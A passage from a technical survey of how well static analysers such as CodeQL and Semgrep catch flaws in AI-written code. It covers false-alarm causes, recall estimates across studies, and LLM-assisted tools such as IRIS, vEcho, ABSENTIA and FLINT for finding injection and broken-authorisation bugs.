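map.put("a", "fixed text");
map.put("b", userText);
String word = map.get("a");
Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + word);
```

The program stores the user's text under one key in a map and reads the harmless text under another, so the user can't affect the command. CodeQL and Semgrep both report command injection, because they treat everything read from a map as tainted once anything tainted is stored in it. Tracking every key separately would take more work, and ignoring maps would miss real flaws. Xiong and Zhang ran four analysers on the full test set, and at least one of them flagged more than 92% of the safe programs. The test set includes many programs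 of this kind, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary code.

The best evidence from real projects comes from *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026). They ran 124 CodeQL security queries on 167 versions of 110 Java projects, each version with a known vulnerability. The benchmark had 213 vulnerabilities, but the remaining versions could not be built and analyzed. They then examined by hand 50 false alarms from each of the ten queries that produced the most.

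| Cause of the false alarm | Share of the 500 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL missed a check or other constraint | 36.6% | Apache Jena deletes a folder named in a web request, but only after checking the name against its list of datasets |
| The code runs where attackers can't reach it | 29.4% | Apache Tika builds an SQL query from strings in an offline evaluation tool |
| CodeQL misjudged who controls or can read the data | 27.6% | Apache Kylin uses text from a request in a file name, but only administrators can run the function |
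| CodeQL misread how the program releases a lock | 5.0% | Apache RocketMQ releases the lock in a clean-up block |
| The sink was harmless | 1.4% | Apache NiFi copies data to an internal stream, which CodeQL mistook for output to a web page |

Most of these causes mirror the ways taint analysis loses a flow. CodeQL has no model of Jena's check, so it doesn't recognise a real sanitiser, the reverse of trusting a fake one. In Kylin, CodeQL traced the data correctly, but whether the result is a flaw depends on who may call the function. Half of the false alarms from the query for SQL built by joining strings came from code that doesn't run in production, such as tests and examples. An agent that writes many tests with each feature could trigger more of these alarms.

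Sajadi and colleagues took the same number of reports from each query, so the percentages don't reflect a typical list of alerts. In the full results, one query that looks for user input in log files produced about 60% of the ten queries' 19,456 false alarms.

These queries also found only 7 of the 81 known vulnerabilities they might have caught. The researchers chose the queries because of their false alarms, so this result doesn't measure the recall of CodeQL as a whole.

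Sajadi and colleagues then rewrote the queries to recognise the harmless patterns. The new queries removed 82% of the false alarms the team had examined, but only about 16% across the full set of reports, because many of the fixes depended on function names in particular projects. The new queries also removed 7 of the 56 reported paths that led to real vulnerabilities.

### Using language models to fill in the missing models

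Writing models by hand for every library is slow, and the list is never complete. In 2025, Li, Dutta and Naik presented IRIS, which automates this work by combining a language model with CodeQL. *vEcho* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes IRIS as working in three steps. The language model examines the library functions a project uses and infers which are sources and which are sinks. CodeQL then searches for paths between them. Finally, the language model reviews each path and tries to discard false alarms.

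This approach addresses the missing-model problem. If the invoice service used an obscure database library, the language model could use a function's name and description to identify it as one that runs SQL, and CodeQL could then follow data to it. But with a correct list of sources and sinks, CodeQL can still lose the flow at a run-time call or a message queue.

Jiang and colleagues built vEcho to get around this limit. It collects possible flaws from CodeQL, the commercial analyser Coverity and a language model that reads the code without taint rules. An AI agent then investigates each one by navigating the code, checking the project's security settings and searching the web. When the agent confirms a flaw, it looks for similar code elsewhere in the project. It also learns from false alarms, for instance by noting that future scans should check whether a suspicious class is ever used.

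On a set of 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, vEcho found 65% and IRIS about 46%. vEcho's false positive rate was also lower, at about 60% against 85%, but both rates are still high for a tool that blocks merges. The comparison doesn't show how much better models of sources and sinks would help on their own, because vEcho also has an extra analyser, its own AI scanner and a more thorough review step. Jiang and colleagues report that vEcho also found 51 previously unknown vulnerabilities in other open-source projects, and that the Apache project confirmed some of the serious ones.

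Coding agents can also edit the analyser's rules, though they often fail without help. Sajadi and colleagues gave Codex and Claude Code 50 false alarms each and asked them to change the CodeQL query so that it no longer reported the harmless pattern. Without an example to follow, each agent succeeded 14 times, and most of their failed queries didn't compile. With one of the researchers' rewritten queries as a template, Codex succeeded 28 times and Claude Code 31 times.

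People can read and test a new rule, then reuse it on every later commit without paying for another call to a language model. But mistakes in the rule also carry over. If a language model wrongly lists a function as a sanitiser, the analyser will miss every flaw whose path runs through that function, including flaws in code written later. Teams therefore need to review changes to these rules as carefully as changes to the CI settings, especially if the same agent writes both the application and the rules that check it.

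## How many flaws static analysers find in AI-written code

Code can pass a static analyser's scan and still have flaws. For example, after the analyser reports a search function, an agent may switch to a parameterised query and pass the second scan, even though the invoice page still returns other customers' invoices. To judge how far to trust a pass, the team needs to know the analyser's recall on code like its own, meaning the share of real flaws it finds. Few studies of AI-written code have the ground truth to measure recall. In those that do, it ranges from 4% to 94%, mainly because the researchers tested different code and used different evidence of a flaw.

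### Two analysers against human labels

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had people label 1,080 Python samples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 prompts. Each prompt targeted one weakness from the CWE Top 25, a list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its code before submitting it, because earlier work had found that this produced the most secure results.

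One reviewer read all the samples, and a second independently read one sample per prompt. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They found 39% of the samples vulnerable. Firouzi and Ghafari then compared these labels with the reports of CodeQL and Semgrep.

| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Semgrep | 0.54 | 0.52 |
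| Both tools agree | 0.30 | 0.76 |

CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the vulnerable samples. Semgrep missed fewer, but nearly half of its reports were wrong. Reports that both tools made were right about three-quarters of the time, so they are worth reviewing first. However, a gate that blocked code only when both tools reported the same flaw would let 70% of the flaws through.

One of the missed flaws was in a function that redirects users to another page. GPT-4o had added a regular expression to restrict redirects to a trusted site, and it often offered this code as secure. But an attacker could put the trusted name before an @ sign and their own site after it, and the address would pass the check. Neither tool reported the function. When the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects, GPT-4o found and fixed the flaw.

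The labels cover only the weakness that each prompt targeted, so a sample labelled secure may contain some other flaw. The tools also reported many other weaknesses, and nobody checked whether those reports were right. Ten answers to the same prompt probably resemble each other, so the study's 1,080 samples provide less evidence than 1,080 independent ones would. GPT-4o is several generations old, and newer models may make different mistakes.

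### What a pass is worth

By these figures, about 32% of the samples that CodeQL passed were vulnerable. Of the 1,080 samples, about 421 were vulnerable. CodeQL flagged 34% of those, about 143, and missed the other 278. Its precision was 0.67, so it also flagged about 71 samples that were not vulnerable. In total it flagged about 214 samples and passed 866, including the 278 it missed.

Before the scan, a sample had a 39% chance of being vulnerable. After CodeQL passed it, the chance was still 32%.

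The same calculation works for Semgrep and for a gate that stops a sample if either tool reports it. The combined gate's recall is 0.34 + 0.54 − 0.30 = 0.58. Subtracting 0.30, the share of flaws that both tools found, avoids counting those flaws twice. All the counts are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

| Samples | CodeQL | Semgrep | Either tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, reported | 143 | 227 | 244 |
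| Vulnerable, passed | 278 | 194 | 177 |
| Secure, reported | 71 | 210 | 241 |
| Secure, passed | 588 | 449 | 418 |
| **Vulnerable share of passed samples** | **32%** | **30%** | **30%** |

Adding CodeQL to Semgrep finds about 17 more vulnerable samples and raises about 31 more false alarms. Code that passes both tools is hardly more likely to be free of vulnerabilities than code that passes Semgrep alone, because Semgrep also finds most of the flaws that CodeQL finds.

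Ordinary code contains fewer flaws than prompts designed to provoke them, so a team needs a version of the calculation that works for any starting share. Odds make this simple. If the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound samples that the tool reports, then

odds of a flaw after a pass = odds before × (1 − recall) / (1 − FPR)

CodeQL wrongly flagged 71 of 659 secure samples, a false positive rate of about 11%. It passed about 66% of flawed samples and 89% of secure ones, so a pass multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.66/0.89, or about 0.74, which lowers them by about a quarter. Semgrep's multiplier is about 0.68. If 5% of a team's changes contained a flaw and CodeQL performed as it did here, about 3.7% of the changes that passed would still contain one. Of the samples tested, 39% were flawed. To reduce that share to 5% among the samples that pass, an analyser with CodeQL's false positive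 rate would need to catch about 93% of the flawed samples.

Passing the scan may still be a good reason to merge code if flaws were already rare. Most of the confidence then comes from the quality of the code, and the scan adds only a little.

### Attacking code that passed

*Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) tested whether code that passes static analysis can still be exploited. Bandit and Semgrep scanned 1,355 Python samples, and neither tool flagged anything in 654 of them. An AI agent then read each of the 654 files and listed the weaknesses it suspected. A second agent wrote attacks for each suspected weakness and ran them in an isolated container. Each agent ran five times per case, and a flaw counted as confirmed only if at least three of the five attack runs succeeded.

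The first agent raised 394 suspicions in 235 files. The second confirmed 120 of them, in 83 files (12.7% of the files that had passed). Another 20 were partly confirmed, and including them raises the total to 95 files, or 14.5%. Attacks failed on 208 suspicions, and 46 tests were inconclusive, perhaps in some cases because the container had no network access or lacked a service the code needed.

Five of the confirmed weakness types did not appear in a single Bandit or Semgrep report on any of the 1,355 samples:

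| Weakness type | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| CWE-338, a random number generator too predictable for security use | 15 |
| CWE-916, a password hash that is too quick to compute | 9 |
| CWE-73, outside control of a file name or path | 6 |
| CWE-770, allocating resources without a limit | 6 |
| CWE-862, missing authorisation | 6 |

The tools caught none of the confirmed cases of these types. Bandit did report other confirmed types, such as path traversal, in other files, so it had relevant rules for them that failed to match some of the cases. A team can look for missing rules by comparing a tool's rule list with the weaknesses the team cares about, but it can find rules that miss cases only by testing the tool.

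The 12.7% is a lower bound for this collection, because the second agent attacked only what the first suspected. It is probably too high for everyday code, because 106 of the 120 confirmations (88%) came from RedCode, a dataset of adversarial scenarios for testing coding agents. In SecurityEval, a curated set of ordinary programming tasks with security risks, the second agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspicions. The researchers describe only one of their three datasets, CyberNative, as model-written code, and that code is deliberately vulnerable.

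Both agents also ran on the same small model, GPT-5.4 nano, so the second may have repeated the first one's mistakes. The second agent confirmed every suspected use of weak random numbers, perhaps because proving that a generator is not cryptographic requires little more than recognising its name. No security expert checked the verdicts. The count also gives every flaw equal weight, although many of the confirmed ones only let an attacker exhaust the program's resources.

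The two agents used about 96 million tokens and took nearly 29 hours, while Bandit and Semgrep scanned the whole collection in 77 seconds. Pourleyli and colleagues therefore recommend attack testing only for selected code.

*SecDrift* (2026) included a smaller check by human reviewers. Its scans of AI-written programs had reported nothing in six weakness categories. Reviewers examined 90 programs from those categories and found 24 of them vulnerable, with cross-site scripting and weak cryptography the worst cases. Without the human review, the lack of reports could have been mistaken for a sign that the model writes safe code in those categories.

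### Why recall ranges from 4% to 94%

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran Semgrep and Bandit on Python code that three models wrote for three benchmarks. They counted only programs that worked, and none of the benchmarks used the scanners to determine whether a program was secure.

On SecEvalPlus, which uses security tests, the scanners reported only 4–6% of the insecure programs. Many of the weaknesses it covers have no code pattern that a rule could match. In BaxBench, models write small backend applications, which the benchmark attacks while they run. The scanners reported 32% of the exploitable applications from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and 42% of those from Qwen2.5-72B. On RiskyPy, recall was 80–94%, mostly because the benchmark includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep reported a flaw in a trial solution.

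In BaxBench, the scanners flagged 57 of DeepSeek's 166 working applications, and 22 of those were exploitable. Of the 109 applications that passed, 46 (42%) were exploitable, slightly more than the 41% for all applications, so those that passed were no safer than average. The scanners most often flagged servers for accepting connections on every network address, which the task required so that the tests could reach them.

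For *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 145 tasks from known vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. They removed the vulnerable region from each and had six models rewrite it. The regions ranged from 1 to 1,207 lines, with a median of 10. They used working exploits to determine which results were vulnerable, then compared those findings with the findings of CodeQL and Joern, another code analyser, on 28,984 solutions that passed the functional tests.

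The analysers flagged 60% of the exploitable solutions (a recall of 0.60), and 87% of the solutions they flagged were exploitable (a precision of 0.87). The ones they missed included some with an off-by-one error in a bounds check. They also flagged 27% of the solutions that resisted the exploit, though some of those may contain flaws that the exploit didn't trigger. The test favoured the analysers in two ways. It used queries for the specific weakness that each task involved, whereas an ordinary pre-commit or CI check has to find a flaw without knowing its type. And about 76% of the working solutions were exploitable, which raises precision.

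The table applies the earlier calculation to these tests. For Lunghi and colleagues it uses the results for DeepSeek.

| Test | Evidence of a flaw | Recall | Flawed before the scan | Flawed among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari, CodeQL | Human labels | 34% | 39% | 32% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 4% | 62% | 61% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, BaxBench | Exploits | 32% | 41% | 42% |
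| Lunghi and colleagues, RiskyPy | Language-model judge | 94% | 45% | 27% |
| Yu and colleagues | Exploits | 60% | 76% | 63% |

Even in RiskyPy, where the tasks suited the scanners, about a quarter of the programs that passed the scans were insecure. That figure is based on only 22 programs, because the scanners flagged nearly every program, secure or not.

Blain and Noiseux (2026) report a more extreme figure in *Broken by Default*. They used Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to prove flaws in AI-written code. On code from 50 prompts, six industry scanners together missed 97.8% of the flaws proved with Z3. Blain and Noiseux, who founded Cobalt AI, argue that only this kind of proof can establish which of these flaws are exploitable. But a function analysed in isolation may accept a dangerous input that the program calling it could never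 pass, so their standard could count flaws that no attacker could reach.

### When the scanner is also the judge

Many studies of AI-written code use a static analyser to decide which code is insecure. Such a study can't measure the analyser's recall, because it doesn't count flaws that the analyser misses. The analyser would score 100% if it were tested against its own reports. Firouzi and Ghafari found nine papers on the security or quality of AI-written code in leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used static analysers to evaluate the code, and four of those involved no manual inspection.

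The totals in their own data can be misleading. Semgrep classified 60% of the samples as secure and the human reviewers 61%, but these figures are close only because Semgrep's errors nearly cancelled out. It missed about 194 vulnerable samples and wrongly reported about 210 secure ones as vulnerable. CodeQL classified 80% as secure, so a study that relied on it would have put the share of vulnerable code at 20%, about half the true figure.

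Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) took more care than most when they compared patches from models and agents with developers' fixes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. They ran CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit on the files before and after each patch and kept a new finding only if at least two of the three tools had reported something in the same file. One of the researchers then checked each remaining finding by hand.

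Across more than 20,000 issues, this left 135 new vulnerabilities in Llama 3.3's patches and 12 in the developers' patches. On a set of 2,294 issues, the agent framework OpenHands introduced 44 vulnerabilities, most of them in three issues, while three other frameworks introduced 2 to 4 each.

The manual check makes the confirmed flaws more credible, but it can't recover any that the tools missed. The researchers also reviewed 60 of the warnings that the two-tool rule had discarded and found that six pointed to new insecure code. That sample is too small to estimate the overall rate, but the rule discarded over 2,600 warnings from the Llama and developer patches. If even one in twenty of those was real, the total of 147 confirmed flaws would nearly double.

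Four of the six real flaws among the discarded findings came from developers' patches, so these findings could also change the comparison between the model and the developers. The researchers call their counts conservative. The counts show that models and agents introduce certain flaws, but not how many flaws a scan in CI would miss.

*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) examined 4,762 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular Python projects and that people had merged or closed without comment. OpenAI's Codex had opened 4,557 of them. The study used only Semgrep to assess security, and 98.53% of the pull requests caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities that Semgrep reported.

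Hasan and colleagues conclude that most of these pull requests left the projects' security unaffected. That may be true, since many changes have nothing to do with security. But the result would be the same for a pull request that added a flaw for which Semgrep has no rule, or that fixed one reported flaw while adding another. The 98.53% figure is based on Semgrep's output, and nobody attacked or manually reviewed the code to check for flaws it had missed.

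In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) tested seven AI tools on prompts designed to provoke 12 types of weakness. CodeQL found no instances of six of those types, including three for which it had no query. The researchers asked GPT-4o to look for all six instead, and it reported 436 flaws, 44% of the study's total. These included 51 SQL injections, which taint analysis should be good at finding.

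But GPT-4o was also one of the seven tools under test, so it judged its own code as well as the other six tools' code. The study has no independent labels to show how many of the 436 flaws were real.

The choice of tool can reverse a comparison between AI-written and human-written code. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compared C++ programs written by AI models and by people. Static analysis flagged both groups at similar rates. Sanitisers, which watch a running program for errors such as invalid memory access, flagged the AI programs 3.6 times as often as the human ones. ESBMC, which searches for possible program states that break a rule, flagged the human programs slightly more often.

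Circularity can also exaggerate a coding model's progress. If a scanner detects only injection flaws, it will report a large drop in vulnerabilities when a new model writes fewer of them, even if other flaws are as common as before.

### Recall on code written by people

Static analysers have low recall on other code too. In a comparison in *QLCoder* (2025), CodeQL found only 20% of 130 known vulnerabilities in real projects, and two other analysers, Snyk and SpotBugs, did worse. The test used a CodeQL version from July 2025, so later releases may find more. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) cites an earlier study in which static analysis detected as little as 12.7% of real Java vulnerabilities.

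CodeQL's 34% on GPT-4o's samples is higher than its 20% on real vulnerabilities, but this doesn't mean that flaws in AI-written code are easier to find. GPT-4o's samples were short answers to prompts about well-known weaknesses, whereas the real vulnerabilities were in large projects. Published vulnerabilities may also be disproportionately those that static analysis misses, because developers who already run a static analyser may fix the flaws it finds before release.

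Yu and colleagues made a closer comparison by scanning human and AI versions of the same code. Their queries missed 17% of the original vulnerable versions but 40% of the exploitable versions the models wrote. One possible reason is that models often include a faulty defence, which a rule may accept as a sanitiser. But the researchers had calibrated their queries on the original versions, which may explain part of the gap. The models also wrote many solutions to each task, so a few tasks on which the queries did badly could weigh more heavily in the 40% figure.

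This is suggestive evidence that flaws in AI-written code are harder for static analysers to find, but one study isn't enough to settle it.

### From short samples to an agent's repository

None of these figures measures the recall of an ordinary CI scan on a whole agent-written repository. Most of the human-labelled evidence comes from short Python samples, and the models in Yu and colleagues' comparison of scans and exploits wrote only one region of an existing project. The exact percentages therefore don't apply to such a repository, and it isn't clear whether recall there would be higher or lower.

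Short samples are in some ways easier to scan than an agent's repository. The source and the sink are often in the same function, so the analyser doesn't have to follow data across files or through a queue. Each prompt also targets a standard weakness, the kind scanner vendors tend to write rules for first. An agent's repository may contain more flaws that depend on the application's policy, such as who is allowed to open an invoice.

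Short samples can also be harder to analyse because they may take input as a plain function parameter, with no web request to show that the data is untrusted. In a full application, the analyser might find the request handler that supplies the parameter and report the flaw. This could be one reason CodeQL reported no SQL injections in Morkonda and colleagues' samples.

The limited evidence from complete applications is mixed. BaxBench applications are complete programs, but the ones Lunghi and colleagues used fit in a single file. In Ong and Vikati's 12 sessions, static analysers reported nothing even though scripted attacks found failures. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied changes to existing projects in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*. They deliberately induced repair agents to write flawed patches, and rule-based scanners flagged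 only a minority of those patches.

The best result for a static analyser comes from its own vendor. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), Snyk reports that Snyk Code found 85 of 101 known vulnerabilities in 20 applications, a recall of 84%. It took 8 minutes, while the AI reviewers in the comparison took 2.4 to 8.9 hours. An earlier version of the benchmark used Snyk Code's own findings as the reference, but the new version uses a curated list of flaws that an attacker could reach.

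The AI reviewers found at least seven real vulnerabilities that were missing even from the new list, all of types that the benchmark scores. Snyk Code had reported none of them, and adding seven to the list would lower its recall to about 79%. The result suggests that a static analyser can find most of the flaws in an application if its rules fit them well, but a team can't assume the same recall for another tool or another mix of flaws.

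A team can roughly estimate what share of flaws its own gate catches by scanning the code just before and just after each of its past security fixes, using the same settings as in CI. It then counts how often the scanner reports the flaw only in the earlier version. The estimate will probably be too high if the scanner originally found some of those flaws, so the team should include only flaws found another way, such as by a penetration test or a customer.

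## Why rules miss broken authorisation and logic errors

Shortened, the invoice page from the agent's commit looks like this:

```python
1  @app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
2  @login_required
3  def show_invoice(invoice_id):
4      return db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?",
5                        (invoice_id,)).fetchone()
```

The query uses a bound parameter, so a taint rule has no dangerous flow to report. Line 2 turns away anyone who hasn't logged in, so a rule that looks for pages without a login check has nothing to report either. But any customer can read other companies' invoices by changing the number in the address. The repair ties the invoice to the caller:

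```python
4      return db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ? AND company_id = ?",
5                        (invoice_id, current_user.company_id)).fetchone()
```

The login check deals with authentication, which establishes who the caller is. Authorisation decides what that caller may do. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, write it as a relation, permitted(u, r), which holds if user u may act on resource r. In the invoice service, the relation is

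permitted(u, r) if company(u) = company(r)

Each application defines this relation for itself. If all users of an application shared their invoices, the agent's original code would be correct. SQL injection, by contrast, is a flaw in any application, so a vendor can write one rule for all its customers.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, define the flaw formally. Let P(q) be the decision that the application's owners intend for a request q, and C(q) the decision that the code makes. The application has broken access control if this set is not empty:

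{ q : P(q) = deny and C(q) = allow }

A static analyser can work out much of C from the code. P is harder to work out because few teams write it down. As Liu and colleagues note, the source code is often the only real specification, so a tool has to infer the policy from the same code it is checking for mistakes.

A rule could report every query that selects a record by a number from the request. It would catch the invoice page, but it would also report every page where other code, such as a function that runs before each request, already blocks users from other companies. To determine that a check is missing, a tool has to search everywhere the check could be.

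### A check that tests the wrong thing

Sometimes the code does contain an authorisation check, but the check doesn't protect the object. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, describe a case that their tool FLINT found in an open-source business-intelligence platform. The function deletes an access token, which other programs use to log in to the platform. Here it is with simpler names:

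```javascript
async function deleteToken(caller, tokenId) {
    const token = { owner: caller.id, organisation: caller.organisation, id: tokenId };
    if (permissions(caller).cannot("delete", token)) {
        throw new ForbiddenError();
    }
    await tokens.delete(tokenId);
}
```

The check tests whether the caller may delete a token with these details. But the code fills in the caller as the owner instead of reading the stored token, so the check always concerns a token that belongs to the caller, and it passes. The last line then deletes whichever token has the given identifier. An attacker who learns another user's token identifier can delete that token, and every CI job that relies on it stops working.

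Yang and colleagues gave this code to the language model that FLINT uses and asked it to find authorisation flaws. The model reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the useless check.

By their definition, a check protects an object only if it meets four conditions on every path to the object. It must act for the logged-in caller, concern the object that the code then uses, stop the request if it fails, and be strong enough for the operation (permission to read an invoice isn't permission to delete it). FLINT found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in popular applications, which break down like this:

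| What was wrong | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The check concerned a different object | 41 |
| There was no check | 40 |
| The request could choose whose permissions the code checked | 12 |
| A failed check did not stop the request | 9 |
| The permission was too weak for the operation | 5 |
| Other | 5 |

A rule that looked only for missing checks could have found at most 40 of the 112.

### ABSENTIA: one route at a time

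Duarte and colleagues built ABSENTIA to recover an application's policy from its source code. It works on routes, the addresses that an application responds to, such as the one for viewing an invoice. First, a language-model agent identifies the framework, the database library, the login system and the application's rules for who may see which records. Two more agents then write search patterns for the application's routes, checks and database queries. ABSENTIA runs these patterns over the code and builds a map that links each route to the code that handles it.

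An agent then examines each route separately. It reads the code and writes down what the route should guarantee, for example that only the company that owns an invoice can read it. Next, it looks for the code that enforces each guarantee. Finally, it tries to describe a request that the code would accept but that would break the guarantee, such as a logged-in user requesting another company's invoice by its number. If it can, ABSENTIA reports the route. Duarte and colleagues call this invariant falsification.

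They tested it in October 2026 on their own benchmark, BAC-Bench, which contains 30 published advisories from 25 open-source projects in Python, TypeScript and JavaScript. (Liu and colleagues used the same name for a different benchmark, which tests repairs.) Half of the advisories concern missing ownership checks. The projects are large, with a median of 151,000 lines of backend code and 220 routes. Each tool scanned the code before and after each fix.

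| Tool | Flaws found, of 30 | Found, and not reported after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 |
| Unstructured agent | 3 | 3 |
| ABSENTIA | 19 | 17 |

Semgrep produced 6,398 findings on the vulnerable versions. Only 66 were in a relevant place, and none of them described the flaw in the advisory.

The unstructured agent used the same language model as ABSENTIA, MiniMax-2.5, but chose where to look. It could take up to 200 turns per project and used 59 on average. In 24 of the 30 runs, it stopped because it judged that it had finished. Most of ABSENTIA's advantage came from making an agent visit every route, which found 18 flaws without the falsification step. Adding that step found one more flaw and cut the average number of reports per project from 119 to 77.

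About half of those reports may be wrong. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked a sample and confirmed 51%. A human reviewer checked a smaller sample without seeing the model's verdicts and confirmed 42%, compared with 43% for the version without falsification. The falsification step leaves the team with fewer reports to read, but the human check doesn't show that those reports are more accurate.

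ABSENTIA missed 11 flaws. Three were in routes missing from the map, and the other eight were in routes that an agent read without reporting the flaw. Of the 27 flaws whose routes were on the map, MiniMax found 19 and Claude Sonnet 5, a more capable model, found 22.

ABSENTIA is better suited to periodic audits, which Duarte and colleagues designed it for, than to use as a required check on each change. A full run costs a median of $44 and up to $316. After a commit, ABSENTIA can reuse earlier verdicts for some routes, but the median share in their test was only 37%. Its answers also vary between runs. On eight of the smaller projects, a single run found 68% of the flaws on average, but only 50% turned up in all five runs. A required check that varies like this could block a change on one run and pass it on the next.

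### FLINT: the model proposes and a verifier decides

FLINT, published in November 2026, is designed to prevent a language model from accepting a check that only looks right. For each function that handles requests, the model lists the stored objects a request can reach and the checks that seem to protect them, but it doesn't judge whether the function is safe. A separate program, which uses no language model, then verifies the checks against the code.

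The verifier accepts the model's list of objects as given, because a mistaken entry can only cause a false alarm. It counts a listed check only if the code supports it, so the model can't clear an object just by listing a check for it. The model can still cause a miss by leaving an object off the list.

FLINT verifies a check by tracing each value in it back to the caller's identity, the request, a stored record or a constant. In the token example, no value came from the stored token, so FLINT rejects the check.

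It then calculates how much authority the caller has over the object at each point in the code, where 0 is none, 1 is read, 2 is write and 3 is full. Reading an object requires at least 1, and creating, changing or deleting one requires at least 2. A verified check raises the caller's authority. Where two branches of the code meet, FLINT keeps the lower value:

authority after the branches = min(authority in branch 1, authority in branch 2)

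Branches that have already ended the request don't count. Taint analysis takes the union of the branches instead, because one dangerous path is enough to create an injection flaw. An authorisation check has to hold on all paths. For the token, the authority is 0 and deletion requires 2, so FLINT reports a flaw.

FLINT starts with the general assumption that a user needs permission for each object a request selects. It refines this policy by checking how the application protects the same type of object elsewhere. In a Mattermost plugin, for example, the functions for deleting and editing a comment checked that the caller owned it, but the function for restoring a deleted comment did not. FLINT reported the difference, and Mattermost confirmed the flaw. FLINT still relies on unverified assumptions about some of the policy, such as that a permission grants what its name suggests.

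Yang and colleagues compared the tools on 69 functions from 35 projects, each before and after a public fix. The table gives averages across projects. Every tool that uses a language model ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Tool | Vulnerable versions reported | Fixed versions reported | Only the vulnerable version reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (without the Go projects) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 17.1% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
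| Language model alone | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Codex | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |

FLINT did much better than the model alone, which saw the same code. The two general coding agents, which could search the whole repository, did better than FLINT, but Claude Code cost four to five times as much per function. Yang and colleagues improved FLINT while running it on these test sets, so it may do worse on new code.

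The agents scored higher than the unstructured agent on BAC-Bench, which managed 3 out of 30. The two studies used different models and set different tasks. Yang and colleagues told the agents which function to examine, while Duarte and colleagues gave theirs a whole project. Together the results suggest that an agent can often recognise a broken check once it is looking at the right function, but has more trouble covering a large application without help.

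FLINT's most convincing result is the 112 new vulnerabilities it found in 44 of the 57 applications searched. The researchers confirmed each one with a working attack between two accounts with minimal privileges. This count doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities FLINT missed. FLINT also raises many alarms. In five complete applications, it reported a definite problem in 49% of the 786 functions that handle requests. The researchers read the 24 reports in the highest-confidence category and judged 8 to be real or plausible flaws, 7 to be minor and 9 to be wrong.

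### Can static analysis find these flaws?

Duarte and colleagues argue that no general set of patterns can detect broken access control, because the right check depends on each application's policy. Their results and those from FLINT support this for the standard rules of CodeQL and Semgrep. But FLINT's verifier is itself a static analyser. The standard rules lack the application's policy, and there are several ways to supply at least part of it.

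Some rules encode one framework's conventions, for example by reporting any route that lacks the framework's usual login or role check. These rules work well when a developer has forgotten the check. But in FLINT's comparison, Semgrep ran such rules and reported vulnerable and fixed versions at almost the same rate. According to Yang and colleagues, CodeQL has a query for missing ownership checks, but only for C#. Neither comparison included C# projects, so CodeQL's zeros partly reflect the choice of languages.

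Other tools infer who owns what from the way an application uses its database. BolaRay, from 2024, infers which of four common authorisation models applies to each kind of record. Its developers identified these models in real vulnerabilities. Under the ownership model, only the owner of a record may change or delete it. This would fit the invoice service, but the four models don't fit every application. *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website where any reader can like an article. A like updates the article's record, so BolaRay wrongly treats it as a change that only the owner may make.

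BolaZ infers the authorisation policy from the queries that an application uses to list records. If the "my invoices" page lists only the invoices of the user's company, the page for a single invoice should return only those invoices. BolaZ uses static taint tracking to follow record identifiers from the functions that produce them to the functions that accept them. It found 35 new vulnerabilities in 10 open-source projects. The method depends on the application applying the right restriction in at least one place. Some applications send every record to the browser and rely on code there to hide the buttons that a user shouldn't press, so the listing query alone doesn't give the policy.

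A team can also write the policy into a rule itself. This Semgrep rule would catch the invoice page:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: invoice-query-without-company
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Invoice query does not filter by company
    patterns:
      - pattern: db.execute($QUERY, ...)
      - metavariable-regex:
          metavariable: $QUERY
          regex: (?is).*from invoices(?!.*company_id).*
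```

It reports any query on the invoices table that doesn't mention `company_id` after the table's name. It also raises a false alarm on a monthly report that legitimately covers all companies. And it misses this version of the page:

```python
return db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ? AND company_id = ?",
                  (invoice_id, request.args["company"])).fetchone()
```

The query now has a company condition, but the company number comes from the request, so an attacker can choose it. The rule misses this error because it only detects queries that have no company condition.

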